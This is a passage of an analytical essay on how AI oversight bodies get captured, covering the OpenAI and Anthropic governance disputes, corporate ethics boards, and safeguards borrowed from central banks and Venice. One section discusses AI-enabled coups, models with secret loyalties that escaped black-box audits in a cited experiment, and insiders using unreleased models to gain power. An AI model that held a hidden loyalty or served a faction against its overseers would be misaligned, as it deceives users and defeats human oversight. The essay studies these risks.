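Cases in which staff have little to gain are more informative. Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse images, which could make drone strikes more accurate. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). The protesters were apparently defending their values, but unselfish employees can still be a faction, and their views on military work may differ from the public's.

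### The charge against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement about 15 years old whose supporters try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Many of them consider the dangers of AI a priority. Critics say the movement's supporters dominated OpenAI's board in 2023 and now dominate Anthropic.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed Altman's dismissal on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" (Fortune, 2023). Three of the six directors had deep ties to the movement, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). Tasha McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funded. Adam D'Angelo's connection was weaker. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board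 of Moskovitz's software company and expressed similar concerns about AI.

OpenAI had told a journalist that September that none of its directors were effective altruists. Even if all three directors who voted with Sutskever to dismiss Altman were, they could not have done so without his vote. Sutskever was sympathetic to the movement's views on AI, but his complaints were about Altman's conduct.

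A better argument for the charge is that the directors belonged to a narrow circle. Semafor cited an early report that they had apparently seen no need to consult lawyers or communications specialists. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the movement, concluded that the world shouldn't rely on "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

Shared beliefs can weaken an oversight body even if every member acts in good faith. Suppose three members of a committee of five share so many assumptions that they are always right or wrong together. Those three decide every vote, so if each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, compared with 84% if all five judged independently. Three directors who had all built their careers in startups could have the same effect, so this is a reason to mix backgrounds rather than to exclude one movement.

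The charge against Anthropic became prominent in September 2026, when a memo by one of President Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the effective altruism movement's network. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is a leading supporter of the movement. Another Trump adviser, the investor David Sacks, described organisations with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that campaigns for tougher regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

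Dario Amodei says he is not a member of the effective altruism movement, and Daniela Amodei said of the label in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that the movement is about more than AI and has long given much more money to global health than to AI. The movement has no leader who could tell a director how to vote, which makes a coordinated plot less likely, although people who know each other well can act together without a leader.

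Judging by its trustees, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors fits the charge less well now than it did in 2023. Its first five trustees that year included Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures' American arm, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Of those five, only Shah is among the four trustees Kahn lists in October 2026, and none of the other three is known mainly for work on AI safety.

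The movement's influence on the staff is harder to measure. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining the company to help design the character of its Claude models. The design of a widely used model may matter more than many board votes. But his example shows only that people move between the two organisations, and a company that wants experts on AI risk will find many of them in this movement.

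Other critics think the movement restrains AI companies too little. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, points out that Anthropic's flotation made many of the movement's supporters and sympathisers on its staff very rich. They now have a financial reason to believe that Anthropic does more good by growing than by stopping. If they backed a long and expensive delay, that would be good evidence that the money had not swayed their judgement.

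Some of the critics are really objecting to the mandate. The memo's author complained that effective altruists put "future hypothetical people over the living", but Anthropic's stated purpose is humanity's long-term benefit. A director who gives great weight to future generations may be carrying out that purpose faithfully. Capture would require a decision that put effective altruist beliefs ahead of humanity's benefit, such as accepting a serious risk to living people to benefit future machine minds. Critics have documented ties and beliefs much better than any such decision.

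### Two outside panels that came apart

Google announced an advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it nine days later. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced eight members who would meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanding her removal. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*.

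James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, rejected that description and accused Google of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob". Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told the Senate that the signatories were only about 2% of the staff, and that Google ended the council because other members were withdrawing. del Guidice (2019), in *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel*, reported his testimony for The Daily Signal, published at the time by the Heritage Foundation. At least one member, Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn the day before the letter appeared, saying he didn't think the council was the right forum.

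Google set up the council partly in response to staff protests over Project Maven, and the council depended on management's goodwill throughout. The petitioners wanted one member removed, but management abolished the whole council. The petitioners influenced who could sit on it, but they can't have captured any of its decisions, because it never met.

In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, regrets its loss. She recalls that the members were going to spend a whole day testing Google's proposed policy on face recognition, though Google never meant them to have executive control. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, told MIT Technology Review that such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Google may have lost some useful criticism, but the council could not have stopped the company.

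The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had a better record. Axon kept facial recognition off its products and withdrew a tool for collecting social media data, and the members believed they had influenced both decisions, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). In May 2022, after more than a year of study, they voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones that carry Tasers. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, Axon was willing to accept meaningful safeguards, but the majority opposed the trial because they thought some police agencies failed to enforce their own rules.

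On 2 June 2022, soon after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to put Taser drones in schools and public places. Axon's ethics board had never examined this use. Nine of its 12 members resigned four days later, and Axon halted the project. Smith had argued that the drones could save lives and that the public needed to discuss them, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon had promised to consult the board, and Smith could have done so before starting that discussion.

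A clear majority of the board voted against management, so nobody had captured its vote. Smith bypassed the members, who had known from the start that they could only advise. Their resignations had more effect than their vote, but not for long. In 2023 Axon again described armed robots as a long-term opportunity and bought a drone manufacturer, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon said it was still exploring the idea and had no product for sale.

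Axon also created a new advisory council that it calls independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it, which gives management a good opportunity to control its agenda and information. The Markup found no public reports from the council on its website, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever opposed anything. The members who resigned gave up what they had called "an unparalleled view" of the products police suppliers were planning.

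### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

Staff's threats to leave carry weight because a company needs them to do its work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. They are mainly concerned with small groups seizing control of a country, and they describe three dangers: AI workforces that obey only an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful models. Each could also leave a company's oversight body with little power in practice, even if it kept its formal power.

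A leader who wants to do something improper normally needs help from many people, any of whom can refuse, resign or tell someone about it. A workforce of obedient AI systems would do none of these things. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

Suppose 90% of a company's staff walk out. The company can still do 10% of its work if people did all of it, 55% if AI did half, and 91% if AI did nine tenths. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If only the people who left could decide which experiments deserved a month of computing time, everything else might soon stop. A few indispensable people could then have more bargaining power than before, and the rest much less.

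Automating a company's work could help an oversight body as well as harm it. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the directors might have been able to keep Altman out. But they would still have needed control of the AI systems. If those systems took instructions from the chief executive's allies, the board could dismiss him without gaining control of the company.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official users but really serves one person or group. A safety committee could approve such a system after a full set of tests and never learn whom it served. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave secret loyalties to models of three sizes and tried to detect them from the outside. What the auditors knew and could do varied across five levels. They did better when they knew whom a model served, but they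 still missed most cases. Checks of the training data reliably found the examples that had created the loyalty.

This evidence suggests that secret loyalties are hard to find, but it doesn't show that any company has created one. An evaluator who can only question the finished model seems unlikely to find one, while an evaluator who can inspect the training data has a much better chance. But the company controls access to that data, so the people under suspicion might decide whether anyone can inspect it.

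Insiders might also keep the best models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and eventually use it to gain power. A committee that only decides on public releases would do little to prevent this. Blocking a release could widen the gap between insiders and everyone else, because the model could remain in use inside the company.

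### Objections to the report's premises

Davidson and colleagues' scenarios depend on AI that does what its users want. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader remarked that if AI could take over a country and then hand power to whoever had asked for it, efforts to make AI follow human intentions would seem to be working. The reader also thought that trying this would make it very easy for a disobedient AI to take power for itself, since the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could still try it.

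A company's AI also can't command an army or a court, and the company needs outside suppliers of chips and electricity. This objection is strong for now, but it would weaken if armed forces and governments also replace people with AI, as Davidson and colleagues expect. Controlling a company's safety committee requires much less than controlling a country, so the objection is less reassuring about oversight bodies.

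Gradual takeovers may also be a greater danger than sudden coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now decline more often because leaders gradually expand their own powers than because of coups. The same could happen inside an AI company. Managers might first let AI write the committee's briefings, then let it choose which incidents the members see, and later let it handle routine approvals. Each step would save time without looking like a seizure of power.

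Overseers could use AI too. Three part-time trustees with a good AI assistant might check more records in a day than a large staff could in a month, which would weaken the advantage that Michels thought full-time insiders had. But if the trustees got the assistant from the company they oversee, they would need to make sure it didn't favor management.

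## Safeguards against capture and their costs

Most safeguards make one means of capture harder and leave the others open. A captor who can no longer dismiss members may choose them more carefully, and one who can no longer pay them may offer them jobs. Safeguards also hinder honest people, who sometimes need to replace a bad member or act quickly.

### Nine seats

Suppose a stewardship council has nine members who serve nine-year terms, and one seat falls vacant each year. A captor who controls every appointment gains one vote a year, so it needs five years to get a majority. By then a government may have lost an election. If early resignations open two extra seats, the captor needs only three years.

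Suppose a legislature, a court and a scientific academy each fill three seats on a nine-member body, and take turns to fill the one seat that falls vacant each year. A captor who controls one of them gets only three votes, although three votes can still block any decision that needs seven. A captor who controls two will eventually have six seats, but will need seven or eight years to get the five that make a majority.

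Both protections fail if the captor can dismiss members at will. A captor who controls every appointment can then replace five of the nine members, a majority, on the first day. If three authorities share the appointments, a captor who controls one needs to dismiss only four of the other six members. Its own three appointees then outvote the remaining two until somebody fills the empty seats. A quorum of seven would prevent this, but the captor could then paralyse the council by dismissing three members.

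If an emergency override lets a president suspend the council's decisions and also decide what counts as an emergency, the president can win every important dispute without securing the council's votes or replacing any of its nine members.

Long terms have drawbacks even when they work. If a captor does get a majority, honest successors need five years to undo it. A member who badly misjudges AI may also stay for most of a decade. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI supervisor whose members serve fixed three-year terms and can be removed only by their fellow members. If expulsion took five votes out of nine, a captured majority could expel everyone else, but if it took seven, a corrupt member and two friends could block that member's expulsion.

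Limiting dismissal to cases of misconduct would avoid some of these problems, but *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules that out for a powerful US federal commission. In companies, owners have found ways round such protection. *AI Governance*, a June 2026 analysis by the investment fund Variant, gives the example of Ben & Jerry's, which got a new parent company, Magnum, when Unilever spun off its ice-cream business. In late 2025 Magnum decided that the independent directors no longer qualified for their seats, and removed them. The directors had kept their powers for 25 years, but the agreement that set out those powers had not secured their seats.

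Variant also describes how The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, avoided a rule that required a two-thirds vote. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada with a simple majority vote, and a court allowed this because the rule did not mention such a move. An AI company's charter would need to protect an oversight body against mergers and relocations as well as direct amendments.

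### Central banks on paper and in practice

Central banks are the best-studied bodies with this kind of insulation. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later, so many countries have passed laws to keep politicians out of interest-rate decisions.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) compared central bank laws with practice in up to 72 countries. They scored each law on 16 features, including the governor's term and who could dismiss the governor, and counted how often governors changed between 1950 and 1989. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Japan's law scored less than half as high for independence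 as Argentina's in the 1980s, yet Japan changed governors only about once every five years.

Across all the countries studied, the legal term of office for central bank governors and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in how often governors changed. Central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher when governors changed often.

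This is good evidence of a gap between law and practice, but weaker evidence that replacing governors causes inflation. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) found in data from 137 countries that inflation makes a governor's replacement more likely. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that the link between turnover and inflation often disappears after controlling for other influences. Cukierman and colleagues also point out that a governor who stays for decades may simply be obedient.

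Later researchers therefore looked at who got the job and why. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists to rate how independent of the government each new governor seemed. Legal reforms did not lead to more independent appointees. Where the central bank could set monetary policy on its own, reforms meant to shield the governor were associated with more political appointments, probably because politicians who can no longer give a governor orders have more reason to choose one who will do what they want without being told.

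This tendency was weaker in countries that were applying to join the European Union or had an International Monetary Fund loan programme, so outside scrutiny seems to help. Inflation was also 0.46 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in governors' independence. But Ioannidou and colleagues acknowledge that governments may choose allies because inflation and debt are already high.

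*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) covers 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. Bolhuis and colleagues used news reports to judge which changes were political. After a political change, interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth sped up for a while. Most of the advanced economies had no political changes, while in four emerging economies at least three quarters of the changes were political. Where most changes were political, long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above the official target. Bolhuis and colleagues found no such pattern for legal independence scores.

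A 2011 study by Vuletin and Zhu found that removing central bank governors early and replacing them with government allies raised inflation, while routine changes at the end of a term did not. Protection from dismissal therefore seems useful, but it does little good if the captor can wait for the term to end and appoint an ally. An AI oversight body needs rules for both dismissal and appointment.

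### Drawing lots

Random selection makes it hard for a captor to know whom to influence. Venice used it from 1268 to 1797 in electing its doge, the head of state, who served for life. Officials drew 30 members of the Great Council, an assembly of oligarchs, and cut them by lot to nine. The nine elected 40 people, cut by lot to 12; the 12 elected 25, cut by lot to nine; the nine elected 45, cut by lot to 11; and the 11 elected the 41 who chose the doge. Each person elected to a group needed the approval of about three quarters of those voting, and the doge needed 25 of the 41 votes.

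In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) worked out how much of the electorate a briber would have to corrupt. The table applies their formula to a large electorate in which everyone else supports a single rival.

| Share of voters corrupted | Briber's chance under majority vote | If one voter, drawn at random, decides | Under the Venetian system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
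| 40% | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 93% |

Under the Venetian system, a briber who had won over most of the council could still lose, which would not happen in a majority vote. But the system also gave a briber with less than half of the voters some chance of winning. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether bribers are more likely to win over a majority or a minority.

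Drawing lots also makes each extra bribe less valuable. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari 2018) models an assembly that votes directly and needs a four-fifths majority to decide. A faction with 19% of the votes has no influence, but one with 20% can force a negotiation and wins a fifth of the time. Bribing a few voters near that threshold can therefore give a faction influence it would otherwise lack, whereas under a lottery its chance of winning rises gradually as it gains votes. Venice also shut the voters away to deter fraud and bribes (Molinari 2020).

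The weakest point was the person who drew the lots. At first this was an appointed oligarch. From 1328 it was the first boy an official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann note that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and released him at the right moment. Drawing lots also did not widen the pool of candidates. The 75 doges elected this way had only 44 surnames between them, and 70 came from families that had sat on the Great Council in 1297.

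An AI oversight body would have the same difficulty, because few people are qualified to serve. Suppose officials draw nine members by lot from a list of 30 experts, ten of whom favour the captor. The captor has about a 10% chance of getting a majority. If it can influence the list so that 20 favour it, the chance rises to about 90%. A lottery among candidates approved by a company would be little better than letting the company appoint the members.

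### A seat for public-interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, wanted regulators to be able to cooperate with companies without being captured by them. A regulator that trusts a company can overlook technical breaches, and the company can spend its money on better ways to reduce harm than the rules require. This trust develops when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but so do capture and corruption. Rotating inspectors prevents capture and corruption, but it also prevents trust, so regulators lose the benefits of cooperation.

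Their solution, which they call tripartism, adds a public-interest group to the dealings between the regulator and the company. The group and all its members get the information the regulator has, and the group takes part in negotiations. It can also sue or prosecute as the regulator can, so it could take the company to court if the regulator ignored a violation. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group.

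The group could also be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the seat and rival candidates to compete within each group, rather than adding another guardian that would itself need watching. Members who had seen the same documents as their representative could tell when a deal was bad and vote for somebody else.

Workplace safety is the clearest example. Elected union representatives accompany the government's inspector, receive the report, and can bring a case if the inspector wrongly fails to act. Most Australian states had adopted a similar arrangement by the early 1990s. Its adoption shows that it is workable, but not that it reduces capture. The rest of the case for it is based mainly on game theory. A critical review, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that the proposal underestimates how subtly interest groups exert influence and is unlikely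 to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

The requirement for full information is the hardest part to apply to AI. A safety committee may see instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, or evidence that the model can help someone make a weapon. Thousands of members of a campaign group should not receive this material. A few vetted representatives could receive it, but the other members could not then check what their representatives had agreed to, so competition for the seat would do much less to keep the representatives honest.

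The right to sue would be easier to extend beyond stockholders. A company could give an outside group a contractual right to enforce a few precise promises, such as completing a named test before release. The company would face more lawsuits, some from opponents who wanted to delay it for other reasons.

### Money, later jobs and staff who object

Independent funding prevents a company from threatening to withdraw its overseer's fee, and it was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled levy on AI companies, so that no single company could punish its overseer by withholding money. The companies would still share an interest in keeping the levy small, and could lobby for that together.

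*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for international monitoring of AI systems that escape human control, recommends relying mainly on donors who are independent of AI companies. It warns that foundations close to a government can attach their own conditions, and that taking money only from the United States and Britain would reproduce the existing concentration of power. Whoever the funder is, funding a body several years ahead helps because the budget can't be cut immediately after an unwelcome decision. Meta does this for its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. The drawback is that advance funding also protects the budget of a body that does poor work.

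Limits on later employment reduce the influence of a prospective job on a member's decisions. Evidence from patent examiners suggests that this influence can be considerable. A two-year wait would have prevented Cuéllar from moving straight from Anthropic's trust into the company's management. A company could still promise a job after the wait, but the member would have less reason to believe the promise. However, fewer good people may agree to serve, especially in AI, where a specialist who can't work for any leading company for two years may have few other places to use the same skills. Paying members during the wait would help.

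Protecting staff who report problems makes it harder for managers to control what overseers hear. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. In their plan, an outside supervisor would see the names of people who objected to a decision, but the public would not. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how much depends on the exact rules. But staff can leak selectively to help a faction. A confidential channel to the safety committee reduces that danger, but it is useless if the committee is already captured.

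### Secret votes and public reasons

A secret ballot makes a committee much more expensive to bribe, as Dal Bó found, and it protects members from individual threats because nobody knows how each of them voted. For the same reason, nobody can tell which members to replace after a bad decision.

Whether members should vote secretly or openly depends on the means of capture. Secret ballots are useful against a captor who has to pay or threaten members after they join, but not against one who appoints people who already agree with it. In that case, they also hide a pattern that open votes would reveal. Most of the known pressure on AI oversight bodies has involved appointments and threats to whole companies, which secret ballots do not address. Open votes therefore seem the better default, with secret ballots for cases where members have reason to fear retaliation.

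Members can publish reasons under either system. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record, made before each important decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The outcome would be added later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming the person responsible. They also want companies to report how many decisions changed after an objection, which is more informative than the number of releases stopped.

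A captured body can write respectable reasons for its decisions, so publishing them works best when they include something others can test. Another evaluator can try to repeat a finding that a model failed all 200 attempts at a task, but an outsider can learn very little from a statement that the model is safe. Naming the people who made a decision can also make them too cautious, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, not how it turned out.

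### Review by a second body

A second body can catch errors and betrayals by the first, but it also gives captors another target. Suppose a captor has a 20% chance of capturing each of two bodies, independently. If both must approve a release, the chance that the captor can force one through falls from 20% to 4%. But because either body can block a release, the chance that the captor can block one rises from 20% to 36%.

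The 4% figure is probably too optimistic, because both bodies may depend on the same experts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out that a specialist evaluator of general-purpose AI could become the only body able to judge its own evaluations. A second body without its own technical staff would mostly check whether the first had followed procedure.

Outside review can still work when the question isn't technical. Variant cites the Hershey Trust, which controls about 81% of the votes in the chocolate company while owning about 8% of the stock. When the trust moved to sell the company in 2002, no other shareholder could outvote it, but Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale. Without the attorney general, the insulation that protected the trust from investors would also have protected a mistake. An investors' "kill switch" would provide a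 similar check, but investors may want to remove the guardians for other reasons.

More overseers also take longer to act. California says the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. If three bodies had to review the evidence in turn, and each needed a day to read it and vote, an attack of that length would be over before they finished.

A sensible compromise is to make stopping easier than starting. Any one body could halt a system for 72 hours, while a longer halt or a restart would need a majority. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two precedents. A single "no-go" from any station holds a rocket launch, and stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move past a limit set in advance. A captured body could abuse this power by halting a rival's system every week, so repeated halts would need a limit. This power is much less dangerous than a general override, because each halt expires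 and the body can't use it to approve anything. It is still unsuitable for a system that people depend on minute by minute, such as one that runs a power grid.

### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

| Safeguard | Adopted | Missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Anthropic's directors will have staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share expires | Anthropic's 2023 design gave its trustees one-year terms |
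| Protection from dismissal | The US Federal Reserve's board kept its protection, but it doesn't oversee AI | Removal only by fellow members |
| Several appointing authorities | Anthropic's trust elects four directors and its stockholders elect three | Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors |
| Independent funding | Donations for METR, public money for the US and UK institutes | A pooled levy on AI companies |
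| Limits on later jobs | OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors cover cooling-off periods | A waiting period for trustees and directors |
| Secret ballots and random selection | No known example at an AI oversight body | Both |
| Published reasons | Evaluation reports by METR and the UK institute | A record of each major decision, written beforehand |
| Protected disclosure by staff | A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks | A right for any employee to stop work on a model |
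| A seat for public-interest groups | No known example at an AI oversight body | Full information, a seat and a right to sue |
| Review by a second body | State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises | An independent body that can stop a release at any company |

Companies have adopted even ordinary corporate safeguards unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they had a board committee responsible for AI risk, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic's board also had a safety and risk committee by late 2026.

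Governments have done more to publish findings than to protect the people who produce them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the UK institute as more transparent than any voluntary scheme, but notes that its mandate changed twice in 15 months. A British bill that would have made evaluations compulsory had not passed by early 2026.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to begin by publishing their decision records, because a company can do that without waiting for its rivals or a new law. Contracts and statutes that let an outsider stop a release would come later. This order is practical, but publication alone leaves a company free to choose its overseers. If central banks are any guide, a company that accepts closer scrutiny will have more reason to use that freedom.

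## Whether the risk of capture counts against rule by small expert bodies

Since every safeguard leaves a captor some way in, one might conclude that nobody should create powerful small bodies in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

1. A body with great power and few members attracts captors.
2. The public can't readily see that a captor controls the body, or take control back.
3. Therefore such power should not rest with guardians, however wise they are at the start.

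OpenAI's history supports the second premise. Three years after the directors reinstated Altman, people still disagree about whether staff and investors captured the board, even though witnesses have testified about it under oath.

But the conclusion follows from these two premises only if some other arrangement would do better, and most of the disagreement is about whether one would. If powerful AI exists, somebody will control it, and the alternatives to a small expert body might be easier to capture.

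### Guardians from Plato to Dahl

In *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato proposed that a city's rulers should be guardians who had passed tests since childhood. He thought people lose their convictions when they are argued out of them or forget them over time, when pain or grief changes their minds, or when pleasure or fear "enchants" them. Examiners would therefore expose candidates to hardship, terror and pleasure, and reject those who gave way. Those who capture overseers today use much the same methods when they mislead, threaten or reward them.

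Besides testing and educating the guardians, Plato restricted what they could own. They could have nothing beyond necessities, had to leave their houses and stores open to anyone, and received fixed pay that covered only a year's expenses. They could not touch gold or silver. He warned that if they acquired land and money, they would become "enemies and tyrants instead of allies" of the other citizens. He later abolished their private families too, so that they would not divide the city over what was "mine".

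Anthropic's rule that its trustees hold no equity is a mild version of Plato's ban on private property for guardians. Such rules remove one motive, but a guardian without property can still want power, status or the success of an ideology. Ordinary citizens in Plato's city also had no way to dismiss a guardian who passed every test and later became corrupt.

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), a defense of the proposed US Constitution, James Madison wrote that even a small republic needs enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few", but not so many that they become a confused multitude. Having more representatives helps because people with a dishonest purpose distrust each other, and they have more to fear when they need to include more people.

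Madison supports only part of the argument against guardians. He thought a chosen body could understand the public good better than the public itself, but warned that its members might win election by intrigue and then betray the voters. He also worried more about majorities that oppress minorities than about small cabals, which a majority can normally outvote.

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the fullest case against rule by expert guardians in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Nuclear weapons are a hard case for democracy because the decisions are complicated and mistakes could kill millions. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture based on the first book, Dahl argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he meant the will to pursue the public good.

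Dahl doubted that experts have any special moral understanding. Suppose one strategy will probably prevent nuclear war, but if it fails, the war will kill nearly all Americans. Another is less likely to prevent war, but if it fails, the war will kill about a quarter of them. Expertise in physics cannot settle which strategy is better. A stewardship council would face similar choices, for example between a cautious policy that delays medical treatments and a faster one with a small chance of catastrophe.

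Technical experts also make mistakes that outsiders foresee. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and critics warned that the Soviets would do the same. The Soviets did, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to one warhead per missile.

Dahl's doubts about rulers' virtue matter most for capture. In *On Democracy* (1998), he wrote that even a ruling elite whose members are worthy at first is likely to abuse its power within "a few years or a few generations". He also asked who would choose the first guardians, who would discharge abusive ones, and whether guardians would pick their successors "like the members of a club", as the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees already do.

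Dahl's main evidence was the record of twentieth-century authoritarian governments that claimed to know the common good. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of those governments took power by force, and nobody had selected their leaders for wisdom. His other observation, that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify, train and remove guardians, doesn't depend on the record of those governments.

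Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true and a reason to choose overseers carefully, but it doesn't justify making them irremovable, because someone who has these virtues when appointed can lose them later.

Dahl did not object to every expert body. He distinguished authority that people delegate from authority they give away for good. In a democracy, the officials who manage nuclear weapons answer to elected politicians, at least to some extent. Under true guardians, the public's only recourse would be revolution. His argument therefore applies fully to a stewardship council that nobody can dissolve, but much less to a regulator that a legislature can abolish.

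### How well elected governments resist capture

One reply is that captors influence elected governments too. The best-known evidence is a 2014 study in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years, and compared the result with the views of people on middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of interest groups.

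Each of these seemed to matter when Gilens and Page examined it alone. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the effect of affluent opinion was 0.76. With the other influences held neutral, a policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when a fifth of affluent people supported it and a 45% chance when four fifths did.

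Bashir (2015) argued that the method can't reliably separate the influence of the two income groups, because they mostly want the same things. He simulated data in which middle-income people had an effect of about 0.4, and the method still gave an estimate of essentially zero in more than a fifth of his trials. He also found 185 cases in the original data where the two groups were on opposite sides, and middle-income people got their way in 47% of them.

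That 47% is weaker evidence of middle-income people's influence than it seems. They were more likely to oppose change when the groups disagreed, and most proposed changes fail anyway, so they could often get the outcome they wanted without influencing anyone.

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, reports that Gilens replied that Bashir's criticism was misplaced. The studies found overall that policy reflects the preferences of the rich more closely than those of other people, but the results varied widely. The gap was much larger in studies that put several income groups into one model, as Gilens and Page did. It was smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies, which is surprising if American campaign money is the main cause.

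Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises a different step, researchers' frequent choice to look only at issues on which income groups disagreed. He argues that this created a statistical illusion known as Simpson's paradox, in which part of the data shows a pattern that is absent from the whole. Enns thinks there is strong evidence that policy responds to the general public, but he notes that the data can't test the influence of the very richest people, who have the most money to spend on politics.

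The safest reading is that elected governments lean towards the affluent by an amount that researchers still dispute. This lean doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because a correlation between opinion and policy doesn't show that anyone intended to steer policy away from the public interest. Even on the harshest reading, government favours the most affluent tenth of Americans, who number in the tens of millions and often disagree with each other, whereas a captor could control Anthropic's trust through three people.

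The findings also compare groups within democracies, so they can't establish that a council would do better. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democracy as the political order that a single class, group or individual is least likely to capture.

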